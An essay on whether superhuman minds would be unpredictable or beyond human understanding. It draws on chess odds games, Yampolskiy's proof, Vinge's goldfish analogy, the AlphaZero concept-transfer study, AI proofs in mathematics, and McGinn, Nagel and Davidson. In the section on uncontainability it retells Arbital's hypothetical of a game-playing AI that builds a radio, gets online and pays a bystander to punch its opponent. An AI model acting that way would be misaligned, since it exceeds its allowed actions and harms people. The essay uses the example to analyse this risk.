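How much skill an agent needs to secure a result depends on the task. AI Impacts, a research group on the future of AI, compares tic-tac-toe, chess and pinball. Most people play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and engines are much better than people at chess, but pinball may be so hard to control that no intelligent being could play it very well. Even a superior mind would not make the result of a task like pinball predictable, because it could not reliably get the result it wanted.

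Skill may also have to overcome a lack of resources. Chess players can test this by giving odds, which means the stronger side starts without some of its pieces. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal, whose rating is about 1100, received odds from Stockfish 14, which has an estimated rating of 3549. In an even game, titotal would have about one chance in 1.3 million according to the Elo formula, and the true figure is probably lower.

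When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. Without two bishops, Stockfish won two games and lost two. Without a rook, it won or drew about 50 games before titotal beat it. When it was missing only a knight, Stockfish won every game.

titotal's method was to avoid serious mistakes and exchange pieces whenever possible. By the usual count, in which a pawn is worth one point and a queen nine, a full set of pieces is worth 39 points and Stockfish had 30. titotal therefore began with 30% more material. If each side then lost its bishops and knights, worth 12 points in all, the score would be 27 to 18, an advantage of 50%. There would also be fewer pieces left with which Stockfish could set traps.

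These results suggest that a large enough advantage in resources beats almost any advantage in skill. But Stockfish was not trained to play without a queen. It also chooses moves as if its opponent will reply well, which is a poor way to win from a hopeless position against someone who makes mistakes.

Developers connected with another engine, Leela Chess Zero, have since trained networks specially for these games. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) describes 18 fairly fast games in which the new network started without a knight against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. The network won 14, drew two and lost two. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025), the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs the odds-playing programs, reports results against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess. Nakamura lost 14–2 with an extra knight and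 9½–4½ with an extra rook. He drew a match in which he had an extra queen and both sides had very little time.

Kaufman says the best strategy for the side with fewer pieces is to avoid even exchanges, since being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4. This is the reverse of titotal's method. Leela also keeps positions complicated, which gives people more chances to make mistakes.

More time helps the human players. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports 31 games played at a Jerusalem chess club in November 2025, in which Leela started without a rook. The humans had an average rating of 2166, around the level of a master. They had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela played at its usual fast pace. Leela won 18 games, drew eight and lost five. This score of 71% corresponds to a rating of 2321, compared with 2909 in very fast games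 against some of the world's top 50 players with the same handicap. The extra thinking time for the humans lowered Leela's performance by roughly 600 points. The humans who won still had to play almost perfectly, and none had an accuracy below 97% by the chess site Lichess's measure.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a public challenge in which the chess engine Leela gave up its queen in exchange for one of the opponent's knights. A $300 prize would go to the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 very fast games. Only Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster rated above 2700 in fast chess, succeeded, by 20 points to 14, while four other grandmasters failed.

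These matches show how large a handicap must be before no one can confidently predict the winner. The Jerusalem report estimates that in slow chess, Leela would be evenly matched without a rook against an opponent rated about 2400, and without a knight against one rated about 2600. A spectator at such a match could predict neither the moves nor the winner, even though Leela is vastly more skilled than its opponent.

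The matches also show that the break-even point is hard to estimate beforehand. The Effective Altruism Forum essay reasoned that AlphaZero without its queen would play at a rating of about 1500, so a grandmaster should beat it reliably. By December 2025, Leela Chess Zero reported that people needed nearly the strength of an international master, or about 2400, to break even with its queenless program in fast games. Even if slow games lowered that figure by 600 points, as they did when the program played without a rook, it would be about 1800, still above the essay's estimate.

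Rated 1100, titotal broke even with Stockfish when the engine played without its two bishops. In the Jerusalem report, experienced adults needed a rating of about 2000 to break even with Leela when it played without its two knights, a slightly smaller handicap. titotal's four games are a very small sample, but most of the difference probably comes from the way the two engines play. Someone who had seen only Stockfish would have badly underestimated what a superhuman player could do with the same pieces.

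Chess players can at least count the pieces on the board. titotal notes that the real world has secret information, new technology and betrayal, all of which favour the more intelligent side. But a machine that people discovered early might be at an enormous disadvantage, since it would depend on them for electricity and computers. We cannot learn from chess which of these factors matters more.

### Yampolskiy's proof

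Yampolskiy turned the chess argument into a formal claim about all superintelligent AI. Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as our inability to predict "precisely and consistently" what a system will do to achieve its objectives, even if we know what they are. His proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
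3. So the person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
5. The supposition is therefore false.

The proof works if "accurately predict" means predicting every decision, unaided and in time to act on it. If it means predicting only some decisions, step 3 fails, because a child can correctly predict that a grandmaster will take an undefended queen without being as good as the grandmaster. The proof therefore shows that no person can predict all of a superintelligence's decisions, but it doesn't show how many they can predict, or which ones.

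Yampolskiy accepts much of this. He says that his result does not rule out statistical predictions better than chance, and that people can often predict what a system will achieve without knowing the steps. He cites research by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. The only way to find the exact future of some of these grids is to run them step by step, yet a much simpler model can predict their large-scale behaviour. He also quotes Michael Nielsen's suggestion from the 1998 symposium that people could exclude futures that the laws of physics forbid.

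His conclusion that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility" is harder to accept, because guaranteeing that a system will never do certain things does not require predicting what it will do. For example, if a chess program checks every move against the rules before playing it, its programmers can prove that it will never make an illegal move, even if they cannot predict any of its moves.

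Yampolskiy also mentions Rice's theorem, the result in computer science that no single method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a given way. People can still prove things about a particular program, especially one they designed with the proof in mind. A complete proof of safety for a superintelligence may still be out of reach because nobody knows how to define "safe" as precisely as the rules of chess, but this is a different obstacle from the one in his proof.

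He suggests, as a rule of thumb, that how much an agent surprises a predictor is proportional to the difference in their intelligence. Tic-tac-toe is a counterexample, since a much smarter player cannot surprise someone who already knows all the good moves. Surprise also depends on how many good options the weaker mind has missed.

### Cognitive uncontainability

Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) describes a broader limit. An agent is cognitively uncontainable when people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds or say precisely what it can and cannot do. Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the people and the setting. In the article's example, a beginner playing a powerful chess program cannot imagine everything it might do on the board, but knows that it will not reach out and knock the board over.

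The beginner can rule that out because the program can only choose chess moves. A more general agent might have other options. In Arbital's example, an AI that plays tic-tac-toe turns some of its own circuits into a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent. The story is fanciful, but it illustrates that forecasts based on a game's simplicity hold only while the agent cannot act outside the game.

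In the stronger version of uncontainability, the agent knows facts that people don't and uses them in strategies that people would not recognise as good even if they saw them. People in the eleventh century might have understood a plan to cool a house with river water, but a drawing of an air conditioner would have meant nothing to them because they did not know the physics behind it. Whether they could have learned that physics is a separate question about comprehension.

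Because of uncontainability, it can be reasonable to forecast that a smarter agent will achieve at least a certain result, but not that it can achieve nothing better. An eleventh-century householder who trusted a visiting engineer could have predicted, without understanding the engineer's machine, that it would cool the house. The householder could not have said with any confidence that a house can never be colder than the river. Forecasts about Leela without its queen set too low a limit on what it could achieve, even though everyone knew the rules and could see all the pieces.

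### Unpredictable agents that are not smarter

An agent can be hard to predict without being smarter than the people watching it. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, an article on Lichess, begins with rock-paper-scissors. A player who chooses each option at random a third of the time, which takes only a six-sided die, cannot be exploited. Anyone who plays against them, even a genius, will win, draw and lose equally often.

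Arbital notes that an AI might also surprise people by searching for strategies they find hard to consider, even if it is less competent than they are overall. Most stories about programs behaving unexpectedly are of this kind. Such cases are likely with the uneven AI of 2026, since a system that is brilliant at mathematics but poor at judging research proposals could surprise people with both its successes and its mistakes. An observer cannot tell from surprise alone whether to expect the agent to win, as Deep Blue and RandomBlue illustrate.

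People also fail to predict one another. The introduction to a debate about forecasting in Cato Unbound, an online journal, reported that of the many forecasts people and organisations had issued for 2011, none was known to have correctly predicted any of the three biggest world events of the first half of that year. The forecasters and the people who brought about those events had the same kind of mind. A failure to foresee the world of 2050 would therefore be weak evidence that superior minds had made it unpredictable, unless forecasters did much worse than they usually do over such a long period.

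## Whether humans stand to superhuman minds as animals stand to humans

Vinge claimed that nobody could explain a superhuman mind's world to humans, whereas a club chess player who fails to foresee a grandmaster's move can usually understand it once the grandmaster explains it. He supported the claim over some twenty years by comparing people with animals, and a goldfish became his favourite example.

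He gave a full version of the comparison in *The Singularity With Vernor Vinge* (2012), an interview for *Wired*. Earlier inventions had consequences that nobody expected, Vinge said, but people could understand those consequences. If a time machine brought Mark Twain into the 21st century, Twain would come up to speed in a day or two and probably have a very good time. Nobody could explain the same world to a goldfish in a way that meant anything to it. The argument runs:

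1. A goldfish cannot understand human beings, however patiently someone explains them.
2. A superhuman mind would exceed human minds as human minds exceed a goldfish's.
3. So human beings could not understand a superhuman mind.

Vinge holds Twain to a low standard of understanding. In two days Twain could learn what telephones and aircraft do, but not how to design a microchip, which most people alive today could not do either. If a rough outline counts as understanding for Twain, it should also count for people facing a superhuman mind. Vinge's conclusion therefore requires that they would fail to grasp even a rough outline.

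### What animals know about people

Hal Finney, a programmer who took part in the 1998 discussion on the Extropians list, examined a version of the argument that used insects. He thought that insects probably don't understand anything. If so, their failure to understand people cannot show what happens when a creature that does understand things meets a superior one. For a fairer comparison, Finney considered something insects do have, a model of the world that guides their behaviour, and asked whether it works as well for people as it does for the rest of an insect's surroundings.

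Finney concluded that it works reasonably well. A butterfly flees from large animals, including people, and some of those people do want to catch it. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have lived off human beings for thousands of years. They could not predict an election, but they do not use their models for anything so detailed. Finney inferred that people could likewise draw some simple, correct conclusions about how posthumans would behave, even if they came nowhere near understanding the posthumans' thoughts.

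Finney's examples are all species that did well. The dodo had no fear of people because no large predator had lived on its island, and it died out within a century of the first Dutch landings. Fleeing protects a butterfly from people only because they resemble the animals it evolved to escape. When people do something without precedent, such as spraying a field with insecticide, an insect's model of them does not predict the danger. Finney's point shows that a simple model can be good enough while the superior creature behaves in familiar ways. It is less reassuring about a superhuman mind that starts to do something new. However, people could revise their model within days, while insects mostly have to wait for natural selection.

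### Whether minds lie on one scale

Hanson criticized the comparison because he thought Vinge was ranking creatures on a single scale of intelligence and assuming that none can understand another much higher on the scale. In Hanson's view, this ignores findings from computer science, psychology and the study of animal behaviour about the many ways minds differ.

He thought the most important difference was between general and restricted systems. Animals have impressive special skills, but very little ability to form abstract ideas from their experience or pass them on. At some point our ancestors acquired language, which can express an enormous range of claims, including claims about what other people think. Whether one mind can grasp the general nature of another then depends mainly on whether it can think abstractly at all and how much it knows about minds. Goldfish cannot think abstractly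 but humans can, so humans would not be in a goldfish's position relative to a more capable mind.

The theory of computation has a clear example of such a threshold. Suppose a device reads a row of a's followed by a row of b's and has to report whether the two rows are equally long. If the device has only ten internal states, it must sometimes fail. There are eleven possible rows of zero to ten a's, so at least two of them leave the device in the same state. If those are the rows of three and seven, the device must give the same answer for both when three b's follow, although only the first pair of rows is equal. More states let the device compare longer rows, but with any finite number it will still fail on some. A device that can also write notes on an unlimited supply of paper can compare rows of any length, and with a suitable program it can carry out any computation that any known computer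 can. According to the widely accepted Church-Turing thesis, there is no higher level of computing ability.

In *Incomprehensible Minds*, Hanson (1998) quotes Damien Sullivan, another contributor to the list, who used this thesis against Vinge. People who expect a thinking machine rely on the thesis to argue that a computer could do whatever a brain does. Sullivan found it incoherent for them to add that the machine would do something no universal computer could do. Hanson agreed. He admitted that the apparent generality of human language and computation had "seduced" him, but he believed that enough people with enough time could understand just about anything important.

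Sullivan's argument shows that people could carry out a superhuman machine's computations, given enough paper and time, but not that they would understand them. A clerk who worked through a chess program's arithmetic by hand would produce excellent moves and might learn nothing about chess. Two identical computers can also have different abilities if one runs a translation program and the other a spreadsheet. So even if the human brain is a universal computer, human thinking might be limited by how it is organised.

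Hanson argued that individuals may have limits on the complexity they can handle, but that humanity as a whole does not, since groups already understand and manage things that no single member could. Sullivan gave the example of a Boeing 747, which supposedly no one person fully understands. A group can understand an aircraft because engineers can divide it into parts that are each simple enough for one person to understand, and other engineers can understand how the parts connect. If a superhuman idea could not be divided this way, a group would understand it no better than an individual.

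Hanson allowed that the most competitive new minds might require concepts that nobody had developed yet, but he saw little reason to think that people could not develop those concepts or learn them from someone who had. As evidence, he pointed to quantum computers, which researchers had learned a great deal about after only a few years of serious work. He expected human foresight to fade gradually into "a fog of possibilities", as it always has, rather than end abruptly.

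### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch goes further than Hanson. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that human beings are universal explainers, which means they can create any explanation that any other being can. Another mind might think faster or remember more, but people can make up for both with computers. On this view there is no such thing as strong superhumanity, at least in understanding.

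Deutsch argues partly from the universality of computers and partly from the claim that the world can be explained. In his view, believing that some part of the world must remain beyond human understanding, even with every possible aid to speed and memory, amounts to believing that the world cannot be explained. He considers this no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

But some minds may be unable to understand an explanation that exists, as goldfish can't understand the explanation of tides. Deutsch must therefore also claim that humans have crossed the last threshold, not just one of several. His best evidence is how far human explanations reach. People evolved to find food and get along with one another on the African savannah, yet they have worked out what stars are made of. But a list of human successes includes only what people have been able to understand, and some philosophers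 have argued that there may be other concepts humans can't grasp.

Suppose Deutsch is right. Universality is still a claim about what people could do with unlimited time, which they do not have. Someone who reads 250 words a minute, eight hours a day for 60 years, gets through about 2.6 billion words. That person could never finish an explanation of three billion words, even if every sentence were simple. A mind that read a thousand times faster would finish it in about a month.

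Some short mathematical statements have only extremely long proofs, so even the cleverest person could not find a short one. Suppose a computable rule could take the length of any statement and set a limit on the length of its shortest proof, if it has one. A computer could then determine whether any statement is provable by trying every proof up to that limit. In 1936 Church and Turing each showed that no program can do this for every statement of formal logic, so any computable limit is too low for some provable statements.

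Deutsch can reply that new ideas make long explanations shorter. Adding the numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 one at a time would take weeks, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives 500,000,500,000 in one line. New axioms can likewise shorten some long proofs, though the enlarged system will have long proofs of its own. Nobody knows whether the thoughts that matter most to a superhuman mind would have short versions.

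Sullivan (1998), in *Re: The Singularity*, a post to the same list, expected people to understand a superintelligence eventually, even in detail, but thought their understanding might be obsolete by then. He compared them to an 8086, a computer chip from the 1970s, trying to crack codes that a far more advanced chip changes every day. The old chip can break any one of the codes given enough time, but never while that code is still in use.

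Deutsch's remedy is for people to improve their speed and memory with machines, and Vinge heard a similar proposal when he first spoke of a singularity. *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024) includes a 2008 conversation in which Vinge recalled discussing the idea with the roboticist Hans Moravec in 1982. Moravec agreed with everything except the word "singularity". He said that he intended to "ride that curve" and that the transition would be smooth and intelligible to someone who took part.

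Vinge accepted this, saying in the *Wired* interview that the later world would be unintelligible "to the likes of you and me", but not to people who had amplified their own intelligence. The goldfish argument therefore applies only to people who stay as they are. But Vinge doubted that people who amplified their intelligence would remain themselves. He told Kelly that someone who became a million or a billion times greater would resemble their present self about as much as an adult resembles the fertilised egg they grew from. In 2012 he said that he understood his own egg as well as it had understood itself, but doubted that it understood him.

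### What Vinge conceded

Vinge admitted in 1998 that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's objection, only an intuition. He apologised that several of his reasons for this intuition depended on assumptions about superhuman minds, in particular that they would resemble networks of computers.

The assumption goes back to Vinge's 1993 essay, where he wrote that strongly superhuman minds could exchange thoughts at widely varying rates, some far higher than speech or writing allows. Parts of a self could be copied and merged, and a mind could grow or shrink to suit the problem. He thought the new era would be too different to fit ordinary ideas of good and evil, because those ideas assume separate, unchanging minds with only limited communication between them.

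Vinge attached to his replies a short essay from 1996 that describes such a world as one "possible flavor of unknowability". He explained it using two familiar models, bacteria and companies. Bacteria of very different kinds pass genes to one another, so a losing strain may still contribute to later solutions. Companies merge, split up and acquire one another's knowledge without anyone having to die. In Vinge's future, billions of reasoning machines do both, joining into vast minds to work on a hard problem and then splitting into smaller ones, some perhaps of human size.

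Readers can easily follow this description, so it is a poor example of something incomprehensible. But they cannot picture what it would be like to be one of these merging minds, which makes the world unimaginable in the sense defined earlier. Bostrom made the same distinction at the symposium. He granted that posthuman experiences might be as inscrutable to people as human experiences are to goldfish, but held that people might still usefully predict much of what posthumans do and how they think.

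Vinge also conceded more than his intuition required when he suggested that a superhuman mind might have an ordinary self-aware part supported by a vast unconscious organisation. He thought such a mind was easy enough to imagine because people already depend on unconscious faculties such as creativity.

If Vinge's picture is right, even a superhuman mind would not fully understand itself. Its self-aware part might be unable to say where its best ideas came from, just as an experienced doctor may sense that a patient is seriously ill before she can give a reason. People would be in much the same position, since they too would receive conclusions without the reasoning behind them. They could still test those conclusions, as patients and colleagues test a doctor's.

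Hanson was largely satisfied. He accepted the phrase "qualitatively less understandable" and granted that future technology might produce styles of thought radically different from ours. His remaining disagreement was about timing. He wrote that most thoughtful people would agree that a billion years of progress could produce a world we can hardly envision, but that Vinge expected such a world within a few years of the first superhuman machines.

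Vinge still used the goldfish comparison ten years after his concession. In his conversation with Orban, he said that a goldfish could not understand what the two of them were doing that afternoon. He described himself as more firmly convinced than most people that we cannot see beyond the event horizon. He did not answer Hanson's point about language in that conversation or in the 2012 interview.

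### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Researchers can now test part of the argument in fields where machines outperform every human. If the comparison with goldfish held for chess, the best players could not learn to understand a superhuman program's play, even with help.

Chess programs and people share more knowledge of the game than one might expect. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that many human chess concepts could be read from the internal workings of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program, although it had never seen a human game and was never rewarded for playing like a person.

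Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched AlphaZero for knowledge that people did not share. They treated a concept as a direction in the internal numbers of AlphaZero's network, and looked for directions along which the program's chosen line of play scored higher than the lines it rejected. They focused on positions where a stronger and a slightly weaker version of the program chose different moves, because ideas learned late in training are more likely to be sophisticated.

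The researchers then applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept was teachable. They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions that called for the concept, trained it on some examples, and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter kept concepts that AlphaZero's games captured better than human games did. It removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving under 2% of the original candidates.

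Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each solved puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, with four puzzles for each concept. Next, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

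| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the players went from 25% correct to 47%. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept because the group was so small. The new puzzles may have been easier by chance, and the players may have learned to look for strange moves in general rather than these particular ideas. A comparison group that studied other surprising positions would have helped to settle this.

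In one puzzle, a world champion missed an idea that an ordinary club player can follow once it is explained. The champion moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to attack, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then withdrew the bishop to that same square. The pawn's advance weakened the shelter around Black's king, so several moves later White could safely give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which are normally worth much less. The same sacrifice would have lost the game if the pawn had not moved.

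The researchers found it difficult to say what positions that share the concept behind the puzzle have in common, and they warn that their own descriptions may oversimplify. The grandmasters called the moves "clever" and "not natural". They apparently learned to use a concept that neither they nor the researchers could fully put into words. Hanson expected people to understand superior minds through language and abstract explanation, but the grandmasters learned from examples, much as a chess pupil does. AlphaZero has no language and was not built to teach, so a superhuman mind that could adapt its lessons to its pupils might teach much better.

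The filters limit what anyone can conclude about the rest of AlphaZero's knowledge, because the researchers taught only concepts that another program had been able to learn. Most of the discarded candidates may have been useless or familiar, but some may have been valuable and too hard to teach. The pupils were also among the best players in the world, chosen because such ideas might be just beyond their understanding. A beginner would probably have learned nothing from the same lesson.

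### How far people understand the AI proofs of 2026

Mathematics offers a harder test, because machines have now solved problems that people had failed to solve for generations. Tristan Buckmaster, who worked on one of them, called it "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". De Toffoli and Duede (2026) quote him in *After Math* when they ask whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics, as many people say it has solved chess and Go. A chess player needs only the winning move, but mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true.

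A simple example illustrates the three ways a person can relate to a proof. The first few odd numbers always add up to a square: 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16.

- Checking: a computer can confirm that a proof of the general rule breaks no law of logic. You then know that the rule is true, even if you have never looked at the proof.
- Following: you can verify the steps yourself. If the first n odd numbers add up to n², the next odd number is 2n + 1, and n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)². The rule therefore passes from each case to the next.
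- Understanding: you can arrange n² dots in a square and notice that the next odd number of dots fits exactly along two sides and the corner, making a square one size larger. Now you can see why odd numbers produce squares, and you may think of trying the same trick with cubes.

Proof checkers such as Lean have made checking a proof almost independent of human ability. People still need to understand the statement of the theorem, which a goldfish cannot do, to be sure that it matches what they meant, but they do not need to read the proof. They can therefore know that a superhuman mathematician is right without being able to follow the proof, provided that they can state the question.

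Following and understanding a proof take longer. On 20 November the mathematician Terence Tao announced several new results in a blog post, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026), listing them "in decreasing order" of how well people had digested them. The result for the Euler equations came first. These equations describe a fluid without internal friction, and the new theorem shows that the fluid's motion can break down in a finite time with no outside force acting on it. Levent Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu, with heavy help from AI, had written a proof that people can read and one that Lean can check. The corresponding result for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction, came next, followed by the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which has consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed.

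The order shows that human understanding can lag behind proof by different amounts, and that "the AI proofs" are not a single class that people either understand or don't.

An earlier result is an example of digestion. In September, Alpöge and Buckmaster released proofs that solutions to several fluid equations, including Euler's, can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Buckmaster explained the main ideas to Tao over the phone, and Tao (2026) summarised the strategy in a few sentences. One starts with a solution and repeatedly adds small, very rapid ripples in a confined region. The slower motion amplifies the ripples exponentially, until they dominate just before the breakdown and become the base for the next round. The ripples barely affect the slower motion, which keeps the construction under control.

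Someone who can retell a proof like this knows more than that it is correct. But this case favoured human readers, because experts knew the general plan before any machine contributed to it. Tao (2026) explains in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* that the work built on an approach by two human mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Their earlier constructions needed a rougher force, a limitation that the new proofs overcame. A proof that rested on an idea unlike anything in the literature would be a better test of Vinge's claim.

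Even in this case, people had to work for their understanding. Alpöge and Buckmaster spent weeks reworking arguments with a large AI contribution into an acceptable form, and they had to publish long before they had planned. At the time they believed they also had a result for a variant of the Navier–Stokes equations, but Lean had not finished checking it and they had no presentable write-up.

Nobody has to do this work once the answer is known. Five days before OpenAI announced its own Navier–Stokes solution, Tao (2026) warned that an AI-generated solution might spoil the problem as a source of further advances. Engineers and weather forecasters already know from experience how well their fluid models work, so he expected a proof either way to change little in practice. The problem was valuable mainly for the ideas people would develop while solving it, and a correct answer that nobody understood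 would provide few of them.

Speed may matter more than depth. If an expert needed a month to digest each of OpenAI's 722 papers from October 2026, one expert would need 60 years to get through them all. Unlike the goldfish's predicament, this is a shortage of labour, which more mathematicians, or AI systems that are good at explaining proofs, would reduce. But if machines build new proofs on results that nobody has read yet, mathematicians will be like Sullivan's old chip, able to understand any one proof but always behind the latest.

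## Philosophical arguments about minds beyond human concepts

Vinge's strongest claim depends on a barrier to human understanding that time and help could not remove, such as a thought that requires concepts humans could never form. A backlog of unread proofs is not such a barrier, because mathematicians could work through it with enough time and help. Hanson and Deutsch denied, on different grounds, that humans face such a barrier. Philosophers of mind and language have debated the same question since the 1970s, mostly without considering machines, and their arguments are more careful than the comparison with goldfish.

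### Cognitive closure

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of it. Closure varies between types of mind, so people can grasp arithmetic although armadillos are closed to it. Closure does not make a property any less real, just as ultraviolet light is real although people cannot see it.

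McGinn thought that humans are closed to the explanation of consciousness. He assumed that some natural property of the brain, which he called P, accounts for conscious experience. He then argued that people cannot form the concept of P:

1. People could look for P by examining their own experience or by studying the brain.
2. Introspection acquaints them with their experiences, but not with the way those experiences depend on the brain.
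3. The senses present the brain as an object in space, and no spatial property seems able to explain why an experience arises.
4. Scientists can infer things they do not see, but they form the concepts by extending what they do see. They arrived at molecules, for example, by thinking of much smaller objects of the same general kind as ordinary ones. Extending what they see in a brain produces only more physical properties, which are no closer to consciousness.
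5. So people will never form the concept of P, although their own brains have it.

He also argued that anyone who had the full theory of how brains produce experience would understand how a bat's brain produces the experience of echolocation. That would require grasping what the experience is like, which humans cannot do.

The fourth step is the most doubtful. Physicists used mathematics to reach the idea of pairs of particles whose states cannot be separated, which is not a small version of anything visible. McGinn himself allowed that mathematical concepts do not seem to come from perception or introspection, and that a mind that formed all its concepts independently of both might easily solve the mind-body problem. But people already form some concepts that way, so he needed a reason why they could not form the one that would solve the problem.

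The third step relies on a feeling. McGinn asked readers to imagine a visible property of the brain that would remove the mystery, and predicted that they would fail. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017) objects that a theory may be within human reach even if people never find it intuitively satisfying. Many physicists would say that quantum mechanics, which they use every day, is such a theory.

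When McGinn (1993) extended the idea to philosophical problems in general, he asked only for "mere respect" for it and granted that nobody could demonstrate it in the usual way. Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, concludes that closure is an intuition rather than an argument. This judgment is a little harsh on the 1989 article, whose steps are definite enough to dispute one by one, though none of them is secure.

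### Questions whose answers nobody could grasp

McGinn's view also faces the general objection that people can state the problem of consciousness, and someone who understands a problem presumably knows what would count as solving it. The philosopher Uriah Kriegel argued in 2003 that it is incoherent to suppose someone could understand a problem without knowing this.

This is convincing for yes-or-no questions. Anyone who understands the question "Is there a largest prime number?" understands both possible answers. But people can ask a "how" or "why" question without having the concepts needed to understand its answer. The ancient Greeks could ask why the sun shines, but they had no concept of nuclear fusion.

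McGinn had already made this point in 1989 with an imaginary mind that can form ideas only by copying what it perceives, as David Hume thought human minds did. Such a mind might notice that the pressure of a gas in a sealed container rises with its temperature, and wonder why. It could never find out, because the explanation involves molecules, which it cannot perceive and so cannot form an idea of.

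The example shows that a mind could conceivably understand a question and still be closed to its answer, but not that humans are in this position. The Greeks' descendants learned about fusion, whereas the imaginary mind stays ignorant only because McGinn stipulated that it would. Consciousness may be a real human example, but nobody can yet tell a closed problem from one that is merely hard.

The gas example also shows that something can be both incomprehensible and predictable. The imaginary mind could take measurements and find that the pressure rises by a tenth when the gas warms from 27°C to 57°C. It could then predict the pressure at other temperatures without ever suspecting that molecules exist.

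Closure in McGinn's sense depends on a mind's type, not its intelligence. He wrote that our descendants would still be stumped if they kept forming their concepts of the world from perception and introspection, however large their frontal lobes became. In *Too hard for our kind of mind*, published in the London Review of Books, the philosopher Jerry Fodor summarized McGinn's view as being that either we are not smart enough for the problem or we are "smart in the wrong way", and added that these may be the same thing.

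A machine that was far more intelligent than people, but intelligent in the same way, would still be unable to grasp what people cannot. McGinn's argument could support Vinge only if the new minds formed concepts by different means, and greater intelligence does not guarantee that. McGinn also left open whether any possible mind could solve the mind-body problem.

### Nagel's permanent nine-year-olds

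The American philosopher Thomas Nagel argued more generally in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that reality may contain things human beings could never conceive of. *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward, 2009) sets out his argument and the opposing view that whatever exists must be possibly conceivable by us. The opposing view is less arrogant than it sounds, because "possibly conceivable" includes things we could learn to conceive of, as someone who has never seen snow could learn to conceive of snow. The view denies only the existence of things that would take a dramatically better mind than ours to conceive of.

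Nagel asked readers to consider people whose mental age never rises above nine. They could never understand some truths, such as Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity and magnetism, but the equations would still be true. Similarly, there might be beings who understand truths that we cannot, just as we understand truths that the permanent nine-year-olds cannot. We can say that such truths exist, although we cannot say what they are.

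This is a better comparison than the goldfish because nine-year-olds can talk, reason and form abstract ideas. If they still face a limit, passing Hanson's threshold of language and abstraction does not guarantee general understanding. A reader who wrote to AskPhilosophers doubted the example, suggesting that real nine-year-olds lack only time and information, and that a nine-year-old brain that kept learning forever might master the equations. That may be true of many children, but some adults with intellectual disabilities speak fluently and never master algebra, even with patient teaching.

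The analogy establishes only a possibility. Some people never reach the understanding of most adults, but that does not prove that a better mind would find anything beyond that level. Edward objects instead that Nagel explained why it is natural to believe in truths beyond us, when his opponents already knew that they were departing from a natural belief and thought they had good reasons. Nagel's chief example of such an opponent was Donald Davidson, whose reasons he did not discuss.

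### Davidson on untranslatable languages

Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, examined the popular idea that different cultures, or different periods of science, organise the world through different systems of concepts. He treated two languages as expressing the same scheme if speakers can translate one into the other. A scheme would therefore be completely alien if nobody could translate any significant part of its language into ours.

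Davidson asked what would make something we could not translate a language. One answer is that it organises the world, or experience, in its own way. But organising requires separate things to arrange, such as the shoes and shirts in a closet. If aliens organise the world differently, it must contain things that both they and we can pick out, and a translator could start with those.

Another answer is that an alien scheme fits the evidence. Davidson argued that a theory which fits all possible evidence is simply a true theory, so an alien scheme would have to be "largely true but not translatable". He thought we cannot grasp what this means, because we understand truth in a language through translation. The logician Alfred Tarski had proposed that a theory of truth for German, stated in English, should yield sentences such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white". The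 second half of this sentence translates the German, so we could not write it for a language that nobody could translate.

Davidson then turned to languages that people can translate only in part. Suppose a ketch sails past and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." The two kinds of boat differ in the position of the smaller mast. Your friend may have misjudged the mast, or may use "yawl" for what you call a ketch. If your friend has good eyesight and a clear view, they probably use the word differently. You can work this out only by assuming that most of your friend's beliefs are true, which philosophers call the principle of charity. Davidson held that interpretation cannot begin without this assumption. We can then identify disagreements only against a background of agreement, and no evidence can force us to call one a difference in concepts instead of a difference in beliefs.

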